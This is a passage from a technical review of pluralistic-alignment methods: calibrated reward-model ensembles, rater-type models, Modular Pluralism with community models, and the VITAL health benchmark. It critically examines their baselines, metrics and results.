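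These baselines differ slightly from the rules in the earlier debate. "Average" here counts every group equally, so a large country has no more influence than a small one, though a bloc of similar countries still has more influence than a single country. The 2025 evaluation defines the minimum separately for each question, whereas MaxMin-RLHF picks the group with the lowest average across all questions. A group that is badly served overall may rarely score lowest on any single question, so APPA's wins over this rule don't show that it would beat MaxMin-RLHF.

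Another limitation is that PluralLLM's predictions of each group's answers supply both the training reward and the test scores, so any opinion it predicts wrongly counts as correct in both. The prompts also ask for the preferences of "a typical group" without naming a country, so the model gives the same answer for Nigeria, Germany and every other country. To raise the lowest score, it has to find a distribution that isn't too far from any group's. This compromise is fair in the max-min sense, but it doesn't show what Nigerians think or where they differ from Germans.

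## An ensemble of reward models that reproduces disagreement

MaxMin-RLHF requires data showing which comparisons came from the same person. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead learn several reward functions from vote counts alone, without knowing who voted or what groups exist. They choose functions that disagree with one another about as often as people do.

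### Matching the share of votes

Suppose 75% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. An ensemble is a set of reward functions with weights that sum to 1. It is calibrated on this pair if the functions that score A above B carry 75% of the weight. Call the raters' share p and the ensemble's share p̂. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

average of (p̂ − p)² ≤ ε

The average is taken over prompts and over pairs of answers that the starting model generates. At ε = 0.01, the ensemble is typically off by about 10 percentage points.

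p̂ depends only on the order of the two scores, so adding 100 to one function's rewards, which was enough to distort max-min, does not change it. The drawback is that the criterion ignores how strongly anyone prefers an answer.

A single Bradley-Terry model can also represent a 75% share, but strong optimisation against it nearly eliminates B. In an ensemble, the functions that prefer B keep their weight and can be used to train separate policies.

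### How small the ensemble can be

If every rater ranks answers consistently, an ensemble with one reward function per rater is perfectly calibrated, but far too large to use. A smaller ensemble can use the reward functions of k raters drawn at random, each with a weight of 1/k. As in an opinion poll with k respondents, the expected squared error for each pair of answers is p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of all raters who prefer the first answer. This is at most 1/(4k) for every pair, so at least one draw of k raters must have a squared error, averaged over pairs, of at most 1/(4k).

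An ensemble of 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, can therefore be ε-pairwise calibrated, however many raters or prompts there are. Twenty-five functions are enough for ε = 0.01. Eight functions guarantee an ε of about 0.031, which corresponds to a typical error of 18 percentage points.

The proof doesn't provide a way to find the ensemble, because nobody can observe the raters' reward functions. Halpern and colleagues also prove that, assuming P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble from the vote shares, even for a single prompt.

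### Leaving out the outliers

A calibrated ensemble could still contain a reward function whose views almost nobody shares. Halpern and colleagues give each function a disagreement score, which is how often it disagrees with a random rater on a random pair. A function is an outlier if its score exceeds

β × (lowest score any function can reach) + (β + 1) × √ε

for a chosen β of at least 2. They prove that outliers carry at most 1/(β − 1) of the weight, and that the ensemble stays calibrated to within (√ε + 1/(β − 1))² after a developer removes them.

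The proof defines the distance between two functions as the share of pairs they order differently. Only a limited part of the weight can lie far from the most central function, since otherwise the average distance would be larger than it is. A developer can find the outliers by comparing each function with the ensemble's combined votes, which requires no new data from raters.

The guarantee is useful mainly when people nearly agree. Suppose the best function disagrees with a random rater on 5% of pairs, ε is 0.0001 and β is 6. A function then counts as an outlier if it disagrees more than 37% of the time. Outliers have at most a fifth of the weight, and removing them leaves a typical error of at most 21 points. But on MultiPref, a dataset used in the experiments, an average of 37% of raters side with the minority, so every function disagrees with a random rater at least 37% of the time. With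 β = 3, the outlier threshold there is above 100%, so no function counts as an outlier.

The definition also has a normative problem, because it treats a small minority with a consistent and reasonable outlook the same as an extremist if their disagreement scores are equally high.

### Training each model on the errors of the others

In practice, Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one member at a time:

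1. Take a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, replace its word-prediction layer with one that outputs a score, and train it so that its Bradley-Terry probabilities come close to the observed vote shares.
2. For every pair, subtract the ensemble's current share from the observed share. The difference is the residual.
3. Train a new reward model from the same starting point, with the residual as its target.
4. Add the new model and choose all the weights afresh to minimise the squared error on the training data.
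5. Repeat until the ensemble reaches a set size or its error on validation data stops falling.

Suppose again that 75% of raters prefer A, and that the first model also ranks A higher. If A comes first in the data, the residual is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. The new model cannot output a negative probability, so training pushes it as far as possible towards B. With a weight of 0.75 on the first model and 0.25 on the new one, the ensemble is calibrated on this pair because it matches the raters' 75–25 split.

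However, the objective as printed can train the new model in the wrong direction on an individual pair. If B comes first, the residual is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25, so the new model learns to give B a probability of 25%, which means it prefers A. When the order of answers is random, the two cases average out to training in the right direction.

### The tests, and a low bar

Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight reward models on four datasets with several votes per pair. The voters are ten existing reward models in PersonalLLM and people in the other three datasets.

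| Dataset | Pairs | Average votes per pair | Average majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

The baseline is an ideal single reward function that always picks the majority's answer, so its squared error on a 75/25 split is 0.0625. On all four datasets, the ensemble's first two to four members were enough to beat this baseline on held-out prompts, and the gains tapered off at around six members. Halpern and colleagues plot the calibration errors as curves but don't report the values.

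This baseline is easy to beat. An ensemble of any reward function and its exact opposite, each weighted one half, predicts 50/50 on every pair and contains no information about anyone's preferences. Yet algebra shows that its squared error is lower than the baseline's whenever the average majority share is below 75%, by a margin of 0.75 minus that share. Going by the averages in the table, this ensemble would beat the baseline by 0.12 on MultiPref and 0.01 on HelpSteer2, and lose by 0.01 on PersonalLLM and 0.09 on Reddit TL;DR, so the Reddit result is the most informative of the four. A single Bradley-Terry model trained on the vote shares would have been a fairer comparison, since it can predict intermediate shares such as 75%.

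### From reward functions to answers

Each reward function can be used to train a separate policy, and Halpern and colleagues propose three ways to use the resulting policies. For distributional pluralism, the system picks a policy at random according to the weights, so about three in four users would get an answer like A on the 75/25 question, and the rest would get an answer like B. For steerable pluralism, it picks the policy whose description best fits the user's stated preference. In a "balanced" mode, which resembles Overton pluralism, it queries every policy and either shows the answers side by side or condenses them into one.

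The policies match the vote shares only if training is strong. Suppose every reward function prefers its answer by a gap of 1.1 and the reference policy gives A and B equal probability. If β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, is 1, each trained policy gives its preferred answer only 75% of the time. A system that samples policies by weight then gives A 62.5% of the time, instead of the 75% that would match A's vote share. At β = 0.1, the system gives A almost exactly 75% of the time. Strong optimisation therefore makes the ensemble more accurate, even though it erases the minority's answer when there is only a single reward.

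As a substitute for training these policies, Halpern and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 50 prompts from the starting model and had every reward function rank them. The rankings differed between functions, though least on the Reddit summaries. But in the examples they chose to print, the top answers differ mostly in tone, length and emphasis. For a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, all five functions shown ranked cautious, neutral replies highest. Every answer came from the same model, so the functions could only rank positions that this model had written. The experiment is decent evidence that the reward functions are distinct, but much weaker evidence that they represent distinct views.

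### What vote shares cannot identify

Suppose raters split 50/50 both on whether a city should ban cars from its centre and on whether it should make buses free. In one ensemble, one reward function favours both measures and the other favours neither. In another, one function favours only the ban and the other favours only free buses. Both ensembles are perfectly calibrated, but if every real person supports both measures or neither, both functions in the second ensemble represent outlooks that nobody holds.

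How much this matters depends on the use. A system that samples a new policy for each question gives the same mix of answers with either ensemble. A steerable system would do worse, because someone who asked for the pro-ban policy would get answers that argue against free buses.

The ambiguity can also affect which answers users see when a single question has three possible answers. Suppose half the population ranks them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. A strongly trained policy mostly gives its top answer, so users would almost never see B in the first case or A in the second. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data cannot settle which answer people rank highest, and that doing so would take rankings or judgements of which of several answers is best. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis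 (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, likewise argue for preferences over three answers when raters' types are unknown.

Halpern and colleagues argue that the true mixture of raters' outlooks can't be recovered, because infinitely many mixtures could produce the same vote shares, so they accept any calibrated ensemble. They also doubt that stable groups are the right target, since preferences shift with context and people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. This is a reasonable defence of calibration as the criterion, but it is hard to reconcile with their description of each reward function as a coherent viewpoint. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a component may predict comparisons well without corresponding to any community. They recommend checking whether it reappears when the data are resampled and whether it predicts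 answers to new questions, and asking people to confirm any label a developer gives it.

### What rater identities would add

Two answers from each person are enough to distinguish the two ensembles in the car and bus example, because the share of people who favour both measures is 50% under the first and zero under the second. Shirali and colleagues show how to train a model that estimates such joint shares from pairs of comparisons by the same rater.

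Knowing which rater gave which answer helps even with a single question. An anonymous 50/50 split can come from two firm camps, from raters who all choose at random, or from raters who have no preference but must pick something. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no test on anonymous votes can reliably tell these apart. Asking the same people the same question twice reveals the two camps, because different raters disagree half the time but nobody contradicts their own earlier answer. Raters who choose at random contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. To detect raters with no preference, developers must let them abstain. The supporting experiments use only synthetic data built to match the theory.

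This is a problem for the ensemble because its theory assumes that every rater has a fixed ranking. Four people tossing coins would produce an average majority share of about 69%, which is higher than MultiPref's 63%. Vote shares from such small panels are poor evidence of settled disagreement, and an ensemble fitted to them could produce opposing policies from raters' indecision.

### Models with a hidden type for each rater

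Two well-known methods use rater identities without sorting people into fixed groups. PAL, short for pluralistic alignment, learns a few prototype preferences and describes each rater as a mixture of them. Variational Preference Learning trains an encoder to infer a hidden vector, and the uncertainty in that vector, from several of a rater's comparisons. The reward model takes the vector as an extra input. Distributional Preference Learning, often discussed alongside these two, gives each answer a distribution of possible scores, for instance a mean and a variance, without inferring anything about individual raters.

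| Method | What it estimates | What data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise-calibrated ensemble | Weighted reward functions that match vote shares | Several votes per pair, which can be anonymous |
| PAL | Shared prototypes and each rater's mixture of them | Several comparisons linked to each rater |
| Variational Preference Learning | A hidden vector for each rater and a reward that depends on it | Several comparisons linked to each rater |
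| Distributional Preference Learning | A distribution of scores for each answer | Anonymous comparisons |

PAL and Variational Preference Learning could distinguish the two car-and-bus ensembles because they use one hidden type to explain all of a person's choices. Distributional Preference Learning could not, because its mean-and-variance form treats the scores of different answers as independent and so doesn't capture which opinions go together.

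Even the variances are hard to interpret, because different scores can imply the same preferences. Mean scores of 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, imply that 76% of raters prefer the first answer. Means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10 imply the same percentage. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that two extra labels per answer remove this ambiguity. One label records whether the answer clears a low quality threshold, and the other whether it clears a high one. In the paper's experiments, other reward models or language-model judges supplied these labels, so the scale reflects those models' standards.

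Linking data to raters also has a drawback when each person labels few examples. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports tests on subjective text classification, a related task, in which each ensemble member learned from particular raters. This worked well when every rater had labelled enough examples to show a stable pattern. On a dataset with 670 raters and uneven coverage, it split the labels into subsets too small to be informative, and the predictions matched the spread of human labels less well.

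## Modular Pluralism: a large model advised by community models

The reward functions of Halpern and colleagues could only rank answers that one language model had written. Multi-model collaboration can bring in text from other models. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) pairs a large language model, the main model, with several small community models, each fine-tuned on texts from one community. When a user asks a question, the community models comment on it, and the main model uses their comments to answer.

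Modular Pluralism trains each community model by ordinary supervised learning, to predict the next word in its community's texts, and leaves the main model unchanged. It uses no reward model or reinforcement learning. The models interact only when answering a question, so a developer can use a main model whose weights are secret and can add a community later without retraining the others.

### Where the six communities come from

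Feng and colleagues started from six copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained each copy for one pass through one of six collections of text: left-leaning, centre and right-leaning news, and Reddit posts with the same three leanings. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Their learning rate of one millionth is low for LoRA, so the community models may have stayed close to the original model. Mistral-7B-Instruct had already been post-trained, so all six inherited whatever narrowing that post-training had caused.

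The collections come from an earlier study of political bias, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023). The study sorted news articles using AllSides, a website that rates the political leaning of news outlets, and took partisan Reddit posts from published lists of left-leaning and right-leaning forums. For the Reddit "centre" it used forums that are not about politics, so this collection doesn't represent political moderates. A classifier removed text that might be hateful.

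To measure how such training affects a model's politics, the 2023 study also trained two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each collection and scored their responses to 62 political statements before and after. The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text, but most shifts were small. On a social scale from −10 to 10, RoBERTa moved by an average of 1.60 points after training on Reddit posts and 0.64 after training on news. The main exception was left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03.

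### Three ways to use the comments

Feng and colleagues use the comments differently for each kind of pluralism.

In the Overton mode, the main model receives the question together with all the comments and writes one response that draws on them. If asked about banning cars from a city centre, it might combine one comment about air quality, another about shopkeepers and a third about disabled residents. (*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later alternative, which trains a single model to write out the views without a separate summarising step.)

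In the steerable mode, the user names a value or a group. The main model selects the comment that best reflects that value or group, then answers with that comment in its prompt.

In the distributional mode, the main model answers once per comment. Each time, the system records the probability that the main model gives to each answer option. It then takes a weighted sum:

P(answer) = w₁ × P(answer | comment 1) + w₂ × P(answer | comment 2) + …

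The weights add up to 1 and are supposed to be the communities' shares of the population. Feng and colleagues suggest, for example, the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents in the United States. Suppose there are three communities with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the main model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 after the first comment, 0.5 after the second and 0.2 after the third. The system's probability of "yes" is then

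0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.53

The 0.9 here is the main model's probability of "yes" after reading a comment. For this to equal the share of the first community that would say yes, the comment must reflect the community's opinions and the main model must adjust its probability by the right amount in response.

The claim that Modular Pluralism works with closed, "black-box" models holds fully only for the Overton and steerable modes, which need just the main model's text. The distributional mode needs the model's token probabilities, so it doesn't work through an interface that returns text alone. A developer could instead ask the same question many times and count the answers, but this may give different results. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating option probabilities, sampled answers and percentages a model states about itself as interchangeable.

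### The baselines and the main results

Feng and colleagues compared the system with three baselines. The first was the main model alone. The second, "prompting", added an instruction to reflect diverse values and perspectives. In the third, "mixture of experts", the main model read descriptions of the community models, chose one, and answered using that model's comment.

The table gives results for the post-trained versions of Llama 2 13B and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), the two principal models used as the main model. The first three rows for each model are percentages, where higher is better. The last row is a Jensen-Shannon distance, where lower is better.

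| Main model | Task | Alone | Prompting | One community model | Modular Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Value coverage | 17.1 | 12.9 | 14.7 | 29.4 |
| | Steering to a value | 33.0 | 34.7 | 40.5 | 56.0 |
| | Steering to a US group | 44.8 | 45.6 | 40.3 | 50.8 |
| | Distance from a country's answers | 0.322 | 0.337 | 0.352 | 0.286 |
| ChatGPT | Value coverage | 19.3 | 17.0 | 13.9 | 29.0 |
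| | Steering to a value | 53.9 | 55.5 | 45.4 | 68.7 |
| | Steering to a US group | 53.1 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 56.4 |
| | Distance from a country's answers | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.418 | 0.316 |

Modular Pluralism has the best result in every row. It also did better on the remaining two of the six tasks, a set of judged comparisons and a test on moral dilemmas. (The next section covers later tests on health questions.) But some of the tasks reveal much more than others about representing communities.

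### Covering more values

The value coverage task used 3,132 situations from Value Kaleidoscope, the project behind the ValuePrism dataset. The dataset lists values for each situation and explains why each one matters. A value counted as covered if an entailment model classified at least one sentence of the response as expressing that explanation. Longer responses have more chances to pass this test, and the comparison doesn't control for length.

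The reported gains of 27.8% for Llama 2 and 50.3% for ChatGPT are relative to the strongest of all the baselines, including those that used the models' base versions. In absolute terms, coverage rose by 6 percentage points for Llama 2 and 10 for ChatGPT, and more than two thirds of the listed values were still not covered.

The coverage scores depend heavily on the entailment model, though. When Feng and colleagues switched to another one, ChatGPT's coverage rose from 29% to 55% with Modular Pluralism and from 19% to 25% without it. Modular Pluralism therefore kept its lead, but the results no longer supported the claim that a post-trained main model covers more values than a base model. The base version's coverage rose from 23% to 65%, which put it ahead of the post-trained version.

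The system also needs a capable main model. With the post-trained Llama 2 7B, adding the community models slightly lowered the coverage of values, from 16.8% to 15.0%. With the 70-billion-parameter version, it raised coverage from 19.3% to 36.3%.

For the judged comparisons, five people and GPT-4 separately chose which of two ChatGPT responses better reflected pluralistic values. Prompting was the strongest baseline here. People preferred Modular Pluralism to it in 62.9% of comparisons and preferred prompting in 17.1%, a margin of 45.8 points. GPT-4 preferred Modular Pluralism in 46.0% and prompting in 29.5%, a margin of 16.5 points. (The paper's text matches the margins to the right judges. A figure caption lists them in the opposite order.)

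The human margin is large but imprecise. The annotators judged 100 pairs in total, and the percentages for this baseline are consistent with 22 wins, 7 ties and 6 losses, so the margin has a standard error of about 13 points. GPT-4 judged 600 pairs, so its margin has a standard error of about 6 points if a third of them involved prompting. Both judges assessed whether a response looked pluralistic, but community members did not assess whether it described their views fairly.

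A summary can also lose information about who holds which view. Asked whether taking down the online forum 4chan was justified, one community model wrote that removal would violate free speech, and another wrote that it might drive users to more hidden places. ChatGPT's response included both points but didn't attribute either to a community. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for conversational AI, warns that without suitable interface design, a plural output can become a single voice again by the time it reaches the user.

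### Steering to values and groups

The first steering task gave the system a situation and a value from Value Kaleidoscope and asked whether the value supports the action, opposes it or could do either. Feng and colleagues tested 21,840 such pairs. The table shows balanced accuracy, which gives the three labels equal weight, so guessing scores about 33%. Llama 2 alone scored at this level, so it had a lot of room to improve. ChatGPT's 13-point gain over prompting is more impressive, but it depended on the "either" cases. When Feng and colleagues removed them, ChatGPT's plain accuracy was 85.5% with Modular Pluralism and 85.1% with prompting.

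It isn't obvious why community models should help here, because none of the six collections represents people who hold a particular value, such as compassion or property rights. The main model may benefit just from reading several extra paragraphs about the situation before it answers. Comments from six copies of Mistral without community training would have tested this explanation, but none of the baselines includes them.

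The baseline with one community model lowered ChatGPT's balanced accuracy from 53.9% to 45.4%, which shows that comments affect the answer. In this baseline, the main model chooses a community model from a description before seeing any comments, whereas in the steerable mode it chooses after reading them. An unsuitable comment can evidently lower accuracy, so much of the system's success may come from the selection step.

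The second steering task used 22,378 sampled items from OpinionQA. The system had to answer as a given group of Americans would, and it was correct if its most probable answer matched the group's most common one, so the score again ignores members who answered differently. According to the appendix of *Modular Pluralism*, only the prompting baseline and the full system received a sentence naming the group, such as a party or religion. ChatGPT scored 53.1% without that sentence and 48.9% with it, and the full system scored only 3.3 points above the higher figure.

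The largest relative improvement over the strongest baseline was 12.8%, for political party, compared with 8.9% overall. Feng and colleagues link this to the political content of the community models. But political ideology, a separate category in the same table, should benefit just as much, and its improvement averages only about 6%. The pattern is therefore weak evidence for their explanation.

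### Matching distributions

MoralChoice is a dataset of scenarios with two possible actions. In the clear cases, where one action is obviously better, the target probability for that action is 1. In the ambiguous cases, it is 0.5 for each action. Feng and colleagues measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between the system's probabilities and these targets. Averaged across the two principal main models, the system's overall distance was 16.1% lower than the strongest baseline's.

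Averaging could account for most of this improvement. Post-trained models tend to be confident even about dilemmas. If the main model gives an action a probability of 0.95 after one comment and 0.05 after another, the average is 0.5, which is the target for an ambiguous case. But averaging can hurt on clear cases. With Llama 3 8B, the distance from the target fell from 0.393 to 0.329 on ambiguous cases but rose from 0.012 to 0.024 on clear ones. The 50/50 target is also an assumption rather than a survey result, so the task measures suitable uncertainty more than agreement with any population.

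GlobalOpinionQA provides survey results. On 28,763 sampled items, Modular Pluralism reduced the distance between the model's answers and a country's by 15% for Llama 2 and 19% for ChatGPT, compared with prompting. Prompting is the fairest comparison because the appendix mentions the sentence naming the country only for prompting and Modular Pluralism. For scale, Sorensen and colleagues put the distance between Japanese and American respondents at 0.26 on questions from the same dataset. With Modular Pluralism, the post-trained ChatGPT was still 0.288 from American respondents, though its base version reached 0.237.

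Averaging may explain part of this result too. Feng and colleagues measured the entropy of ChatGPT's answers on OpinionQA, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more options. The system raised entropy from 0.40 to 0.71 for the post-trained version but left it almost unchanged, at about 1.06, for the base version. They argue from the base version's result that the system doesn't use higher entropy as a shortcut. This argument is reasonable for base models, whose distance from survey answers also fell, but it doesn't rule out the shortcut for post-trained models.

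*Modular Pluralism* does not compare its method with a simple baseline that corrects the main model's overconfidence using a single number, called a temperature, to make all its answer distributions flatter or sharper. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tried this on OpinionQA with a small Llama model. The results were measured by Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move along the scale of answers. Using one temperature for all questions reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.17, while fine-tuning on survey answers reached 0.13 on new questions. In that experiment, the temperature achieved more than half of fine-tuning's improvement without any information about communities.

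### Does the main model use the comments?

The system can represent a community only if the main model passes on what the community model wrote. To test this, Feng and colleagues used an entailment model to check whether each comment implied at least one sentence of the final response. On average, 51.2% of comments did, with 57.7% for the Reddit models and 44.7% for the news models. There was no significant difference between left, centre and right models. Of the sentences in the responses, 33.8% didn't follow from any comment, so the main model had added them.

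Feng and colleagues' conclusion that main models are generally faithful to the comments is stronger than their figures support. About half of the comments failed the test, even though a comment that may run to several hundred words needed only one matching sentence to pass. Some of these failures are probably false alarms, since entailment models can miss a point that the main model has reworded or merged with another, and the value coverage results changed a great deal with the choice of entailment model. A comment can also pass because one bland sentence matches, even if the main model leaves out the comment's actual position.

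The main model's additions can make a response more pluralistic. In one printed example, the question is about putting an injured animal out of its misery. The outputs of all six community models accept euthanasia in at least some circumstances and differ mostly in how much they stress vets, alternatives or the owner's feelings. The main model added the strongest objection, that every living creature has a right to live and humans should not decide when an animal dies. But this view came from the main model's own training, and someone who counted the perspectives in the response would wrongly credit it to the communities.

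### Adding a missing community

The six default collections are mostly American or Western, and the results reflect this. On GlobalOpinionQA, Feng and colleagues report the largest improvement for the United States, at 25.8%, and the smallest for Nigeria, at 9.3%. With the base version of Llama 2 13B, the system did worse on Nigeria than prompting, scoring 0.296 against 0.260 (lower is better).

Because the design is modular, developers can try to improve weak results by adding community models. Feng and colleagues trained more community models on CultureBank, a collection of texts about cultural practices, one per continent. They then added either the Asian or the African model to the original six and repeated the test. The Asian model reduced the distance for Japan and India by an average of 5.2%, and the African model reduced it for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%. Results for the other countries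 stayed about the same.

This is the best evidence in the paper for modularity, because the improvement appears where the new texts should make a difference. But the improvement is small, since the distances were around 0.3 and a reduction of 5 to 7% is about 0.02. If Feng and colleagues kept their default of equal weights, the new model had only a seventh of the total weight, even for the countries it was meant to represent. A single model also had to represent both Japan and India.

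A related experiment replaced the political models entirely. With ChatGPT as the main model, the results for the three pools were:

| Pool of community models | Value coverage | Distance from a country's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Political news and Reddit | 29.0% | 0.316 |
| Continental cultures | 25.8% | 0.322 |
| Both together | 37.8% | 0.300 |

The combined pool did best, but it also contained the most models, so the comparison doesn't separate variety from quantity. The second row is more surprising. If a collection of texts stood for the people it describes, models of the world's continents should predict opinions around the world better than models of American political media. They did slightly worse. One possible reason is that CultureBank covers customs, while the surveys ask about politics and society. (The same experiment with Llama 2 is hard to use. Its first row, labelled as the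 13B model, repeats figures that another table gives for the 7B model.)

### Does a collection of texts stand for a community?

Jo argues that Modular Pluralism assumes each community model represents its population well, and that this assumption is strong and hard to test.

There are reasons to agree that this assumption is strong. Journalists write the news articles, which may differ considerably from what readers think. Reddit posts come only from people who choose to post. The hate speech filter is sensible for a public system, but it makes the sample less faithful by removing some of what a community writes. The 2023 study also found that further training moved the politics of RoBERTa and GPT-2 only slightly. If that is usually the case, the six copies of Mistral may mostly share Mistral's opinions.

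Developers can test the assumption for some communities. OpinionQA contains the answers of Democrats and Republicans, so a developer could give the same questions to the left-leaning and right-leaning community models, without a main model, and compare their answers with the survey responses. Feng and colleagues evaluate only the complete system. The assumption is hard to test for communities that no survey covers, which are often the ones a developer would most want to add.

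Jo's own method avoids the assumption by training directly on survey answers, but it needs those surveys and has side effects. A model that Jo trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its creative abilities. Community models need only text, and training them doesn't change the main model.

Describing a community to the main model in a prompt, instead of using a community model, may not be enough. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) gave 17 language models profiles of Reddit communities and asked which of about four comments each community would prefer. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Accuracy was markedly lower for communities with few subscribers. These results support using specialised models, but small communities have less text to train them on, so the groups that most need a community model may get the worst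 ones. Lin and Wei also had to estimate preferences from Reddit's net vote scores, so the benchmark's correct answers are uncertain.

### Do the weights match a population?

Even perfect community models would have to be weighted correctly. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a weighted sum estimates how common an opinion is only if the components divide the population in a justified way and the weights correspond to that division. Registered Democrats, Republicans and independents come close to such a division of American voters, because each voter belongs to one category. The audiences of left-leaning news, right-leaning news and non-political Reddit forums don't divide the population this way, since one person can belong to all three and many people belong to none.

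The experiments didn't use population weights. According to the appendix, the weights were equal by default, so each of the six models counted for a sixth whether the question concerned Americans, Nigerians or Japanese people. The GlobalOpinionQA results are therefore evidence for averaging over several comments, but they don't test weighting communities by size.

Like any average over groups, equal weights make the result depend on how a developer draws the boundaries. In the earlier example, equal weights for the three communities would give "yes" a probability of 0.53, almost the same as the population weights. But if the developer splits the first community into two models with the same opinions, the average becomes

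(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.625

Support has risen by more than 9 points, although no one's opinion has changed. With population weights, the two new models would share the original weight of 0.3 and the total would stay at 0.53. But even with better weights, a group's view that no community model expresses can enter the sum only through the main model.

The Overton mode avoids the problem of weights because it doesn't report how common each view is. Its output still depends on which communities are in the pool, and developers have to choose these without a rule from the system. Feng and colleagues recognise that a hateful fringe group could train its own community model and that a badly designed pool could reinforce stereotypes. They ask developers to exclude models built for malicious purposes and to include a broader range of communities. Developers must still use their own judgement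 in harder cases, such as a community whose sincere views many others consider hateful.

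## Modular Pluralism tested on health questions

Health questions are a hard test for Modular Pluralism because its default community models learned from political news and Reddit. People's views on whether to vaccinate a child or hasten a dying relative's death vary with religion, culture and experience of illness, as well as political party. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of such questions, on which Modular Pluralism usually did worse than simply adding a one-sentence instruction to the prompt.

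### What VITAL contains

Shetty and colleagues started with collections like those in the original tests: situations from Value Kaleidoscope, survey questions from the United States and other countries, and moral dilemmas with two options. They then used FLAN-T5, a Google language model, to select health scenarios on which opinions often conflict, giving it a few labelled examples in the prompt. Abstaining from vaccination, for example, counted as such a scenario, while regular hand-washing did not.

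In the resulting benchmark, 1,649 situations test value coverage, 15,340 items test steering to a value or a group, and 1,857 multiple-choice questions test how well a model matches a distribution of answers. The number of distinct situations is probably close to 1,649, although the headline count is 13,601. That count includes 11,952 steering items, each of which pairs a situation with one value, and 11,952 is almost exactly 1,649 times the average of 7.24 values per situation.

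Human annotators checked a tenth of the dataset and judged 80% of that sample to be about health. Their agreement was moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The 80% appears to be an unweighted average of the dataset's three parts. Weighting by size gives about 77%, because the steering part is by far the largest and had the lowest share, 75.6%. Some items, such as those about spanking one's children, are arguably about health. But VITAL also has clusters of 88 items about killing animals and pests and 82 about sacrificing one life to save several, which seem further from health.

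The experiments used eight main models, each in a base and a post-trained version, and the same four methods as the original tests. The community models were again the six political ones.

### Value coverage

The table gives value coverage for the post-trained models, in percent.

| Main model | Alone | Prompting | One community model | Modular Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 19.6 | 15.4 |
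| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 20.2 | 14.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 20.8 | 23.7 | 19.7 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 26.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 28.1 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.2 | 25.1 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.8 | 18.1 |

Shetty and colleagues write that both prompting and the plain model beat Modular Pluralism on all eight models, in both base and post-trained versions, but their results contain three exceptions. With the base version of Llama 3 8B, Modular Pluralism came first with 20.0%, against 16.0% for prompting and 13.2% for the plain model. It also came first with davinci-002, which stood in for a base version of ChatGPT, scoring 18.5% against 17.4% and 12.7% respectively. With the post-trained Llama 3 8B, it beat the plain model but not prompting.

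Answer length explains part of the gap. ChatGPT's answers averaged 11.6 sentences with prompting and 5.2 with Modular Pluralism, and longer answers tend to score higher on value coverage. Modular Pluralism covered more per sentence than prompting on six of the eight post-trained models. But shorter answers have an advantage on that measure because later sentences tend to repeat earlier points, so the result doesn't show that Modular Pluralism is better. It's still unclear how Modular Pluralism would do if someone told the main model to write a longer summary.

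It is also unclear whether the change of topic caused the reversal, because something about the baseline changed too. In the original tests, instructing ChatGPT to reflect diverse values slightly lowered its coverage, whereas here a similar instruction raised it by more than 5 points.

### Steering and distributions

Results were worse for steering. When asked whether a given value supports or opposes an action, ChatGPT was right 65.6% of the time alone, 69.8% with prompting and 47.0% with Modular Pluralism. On survey questions, where it had to answer as a particular group would, the figures were 54.5%, 58.6% and 48.7%. Modular Pluralism improved all three Llama 2 models on the value task, raising the 13B version from 19.8% to 35.1% and the 7B and 70B versions by less than 4 points each. But all three still scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. A capable main model can probably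 already infer what a value like autonomy implies, so that a comment from a model trained on partisan news can only make its answers less accurate.

Modular Pluralism did better at matching distributions. On poll questions, it came closest to people's answers for six of the eight post-trained models, and it reduced ChatGPT's Jensen-Shannon distance from 0.374 to 0.274. On moral dilemmas, where the targets are again assumed rather than surveyed, it was the best method for four of the eight models.

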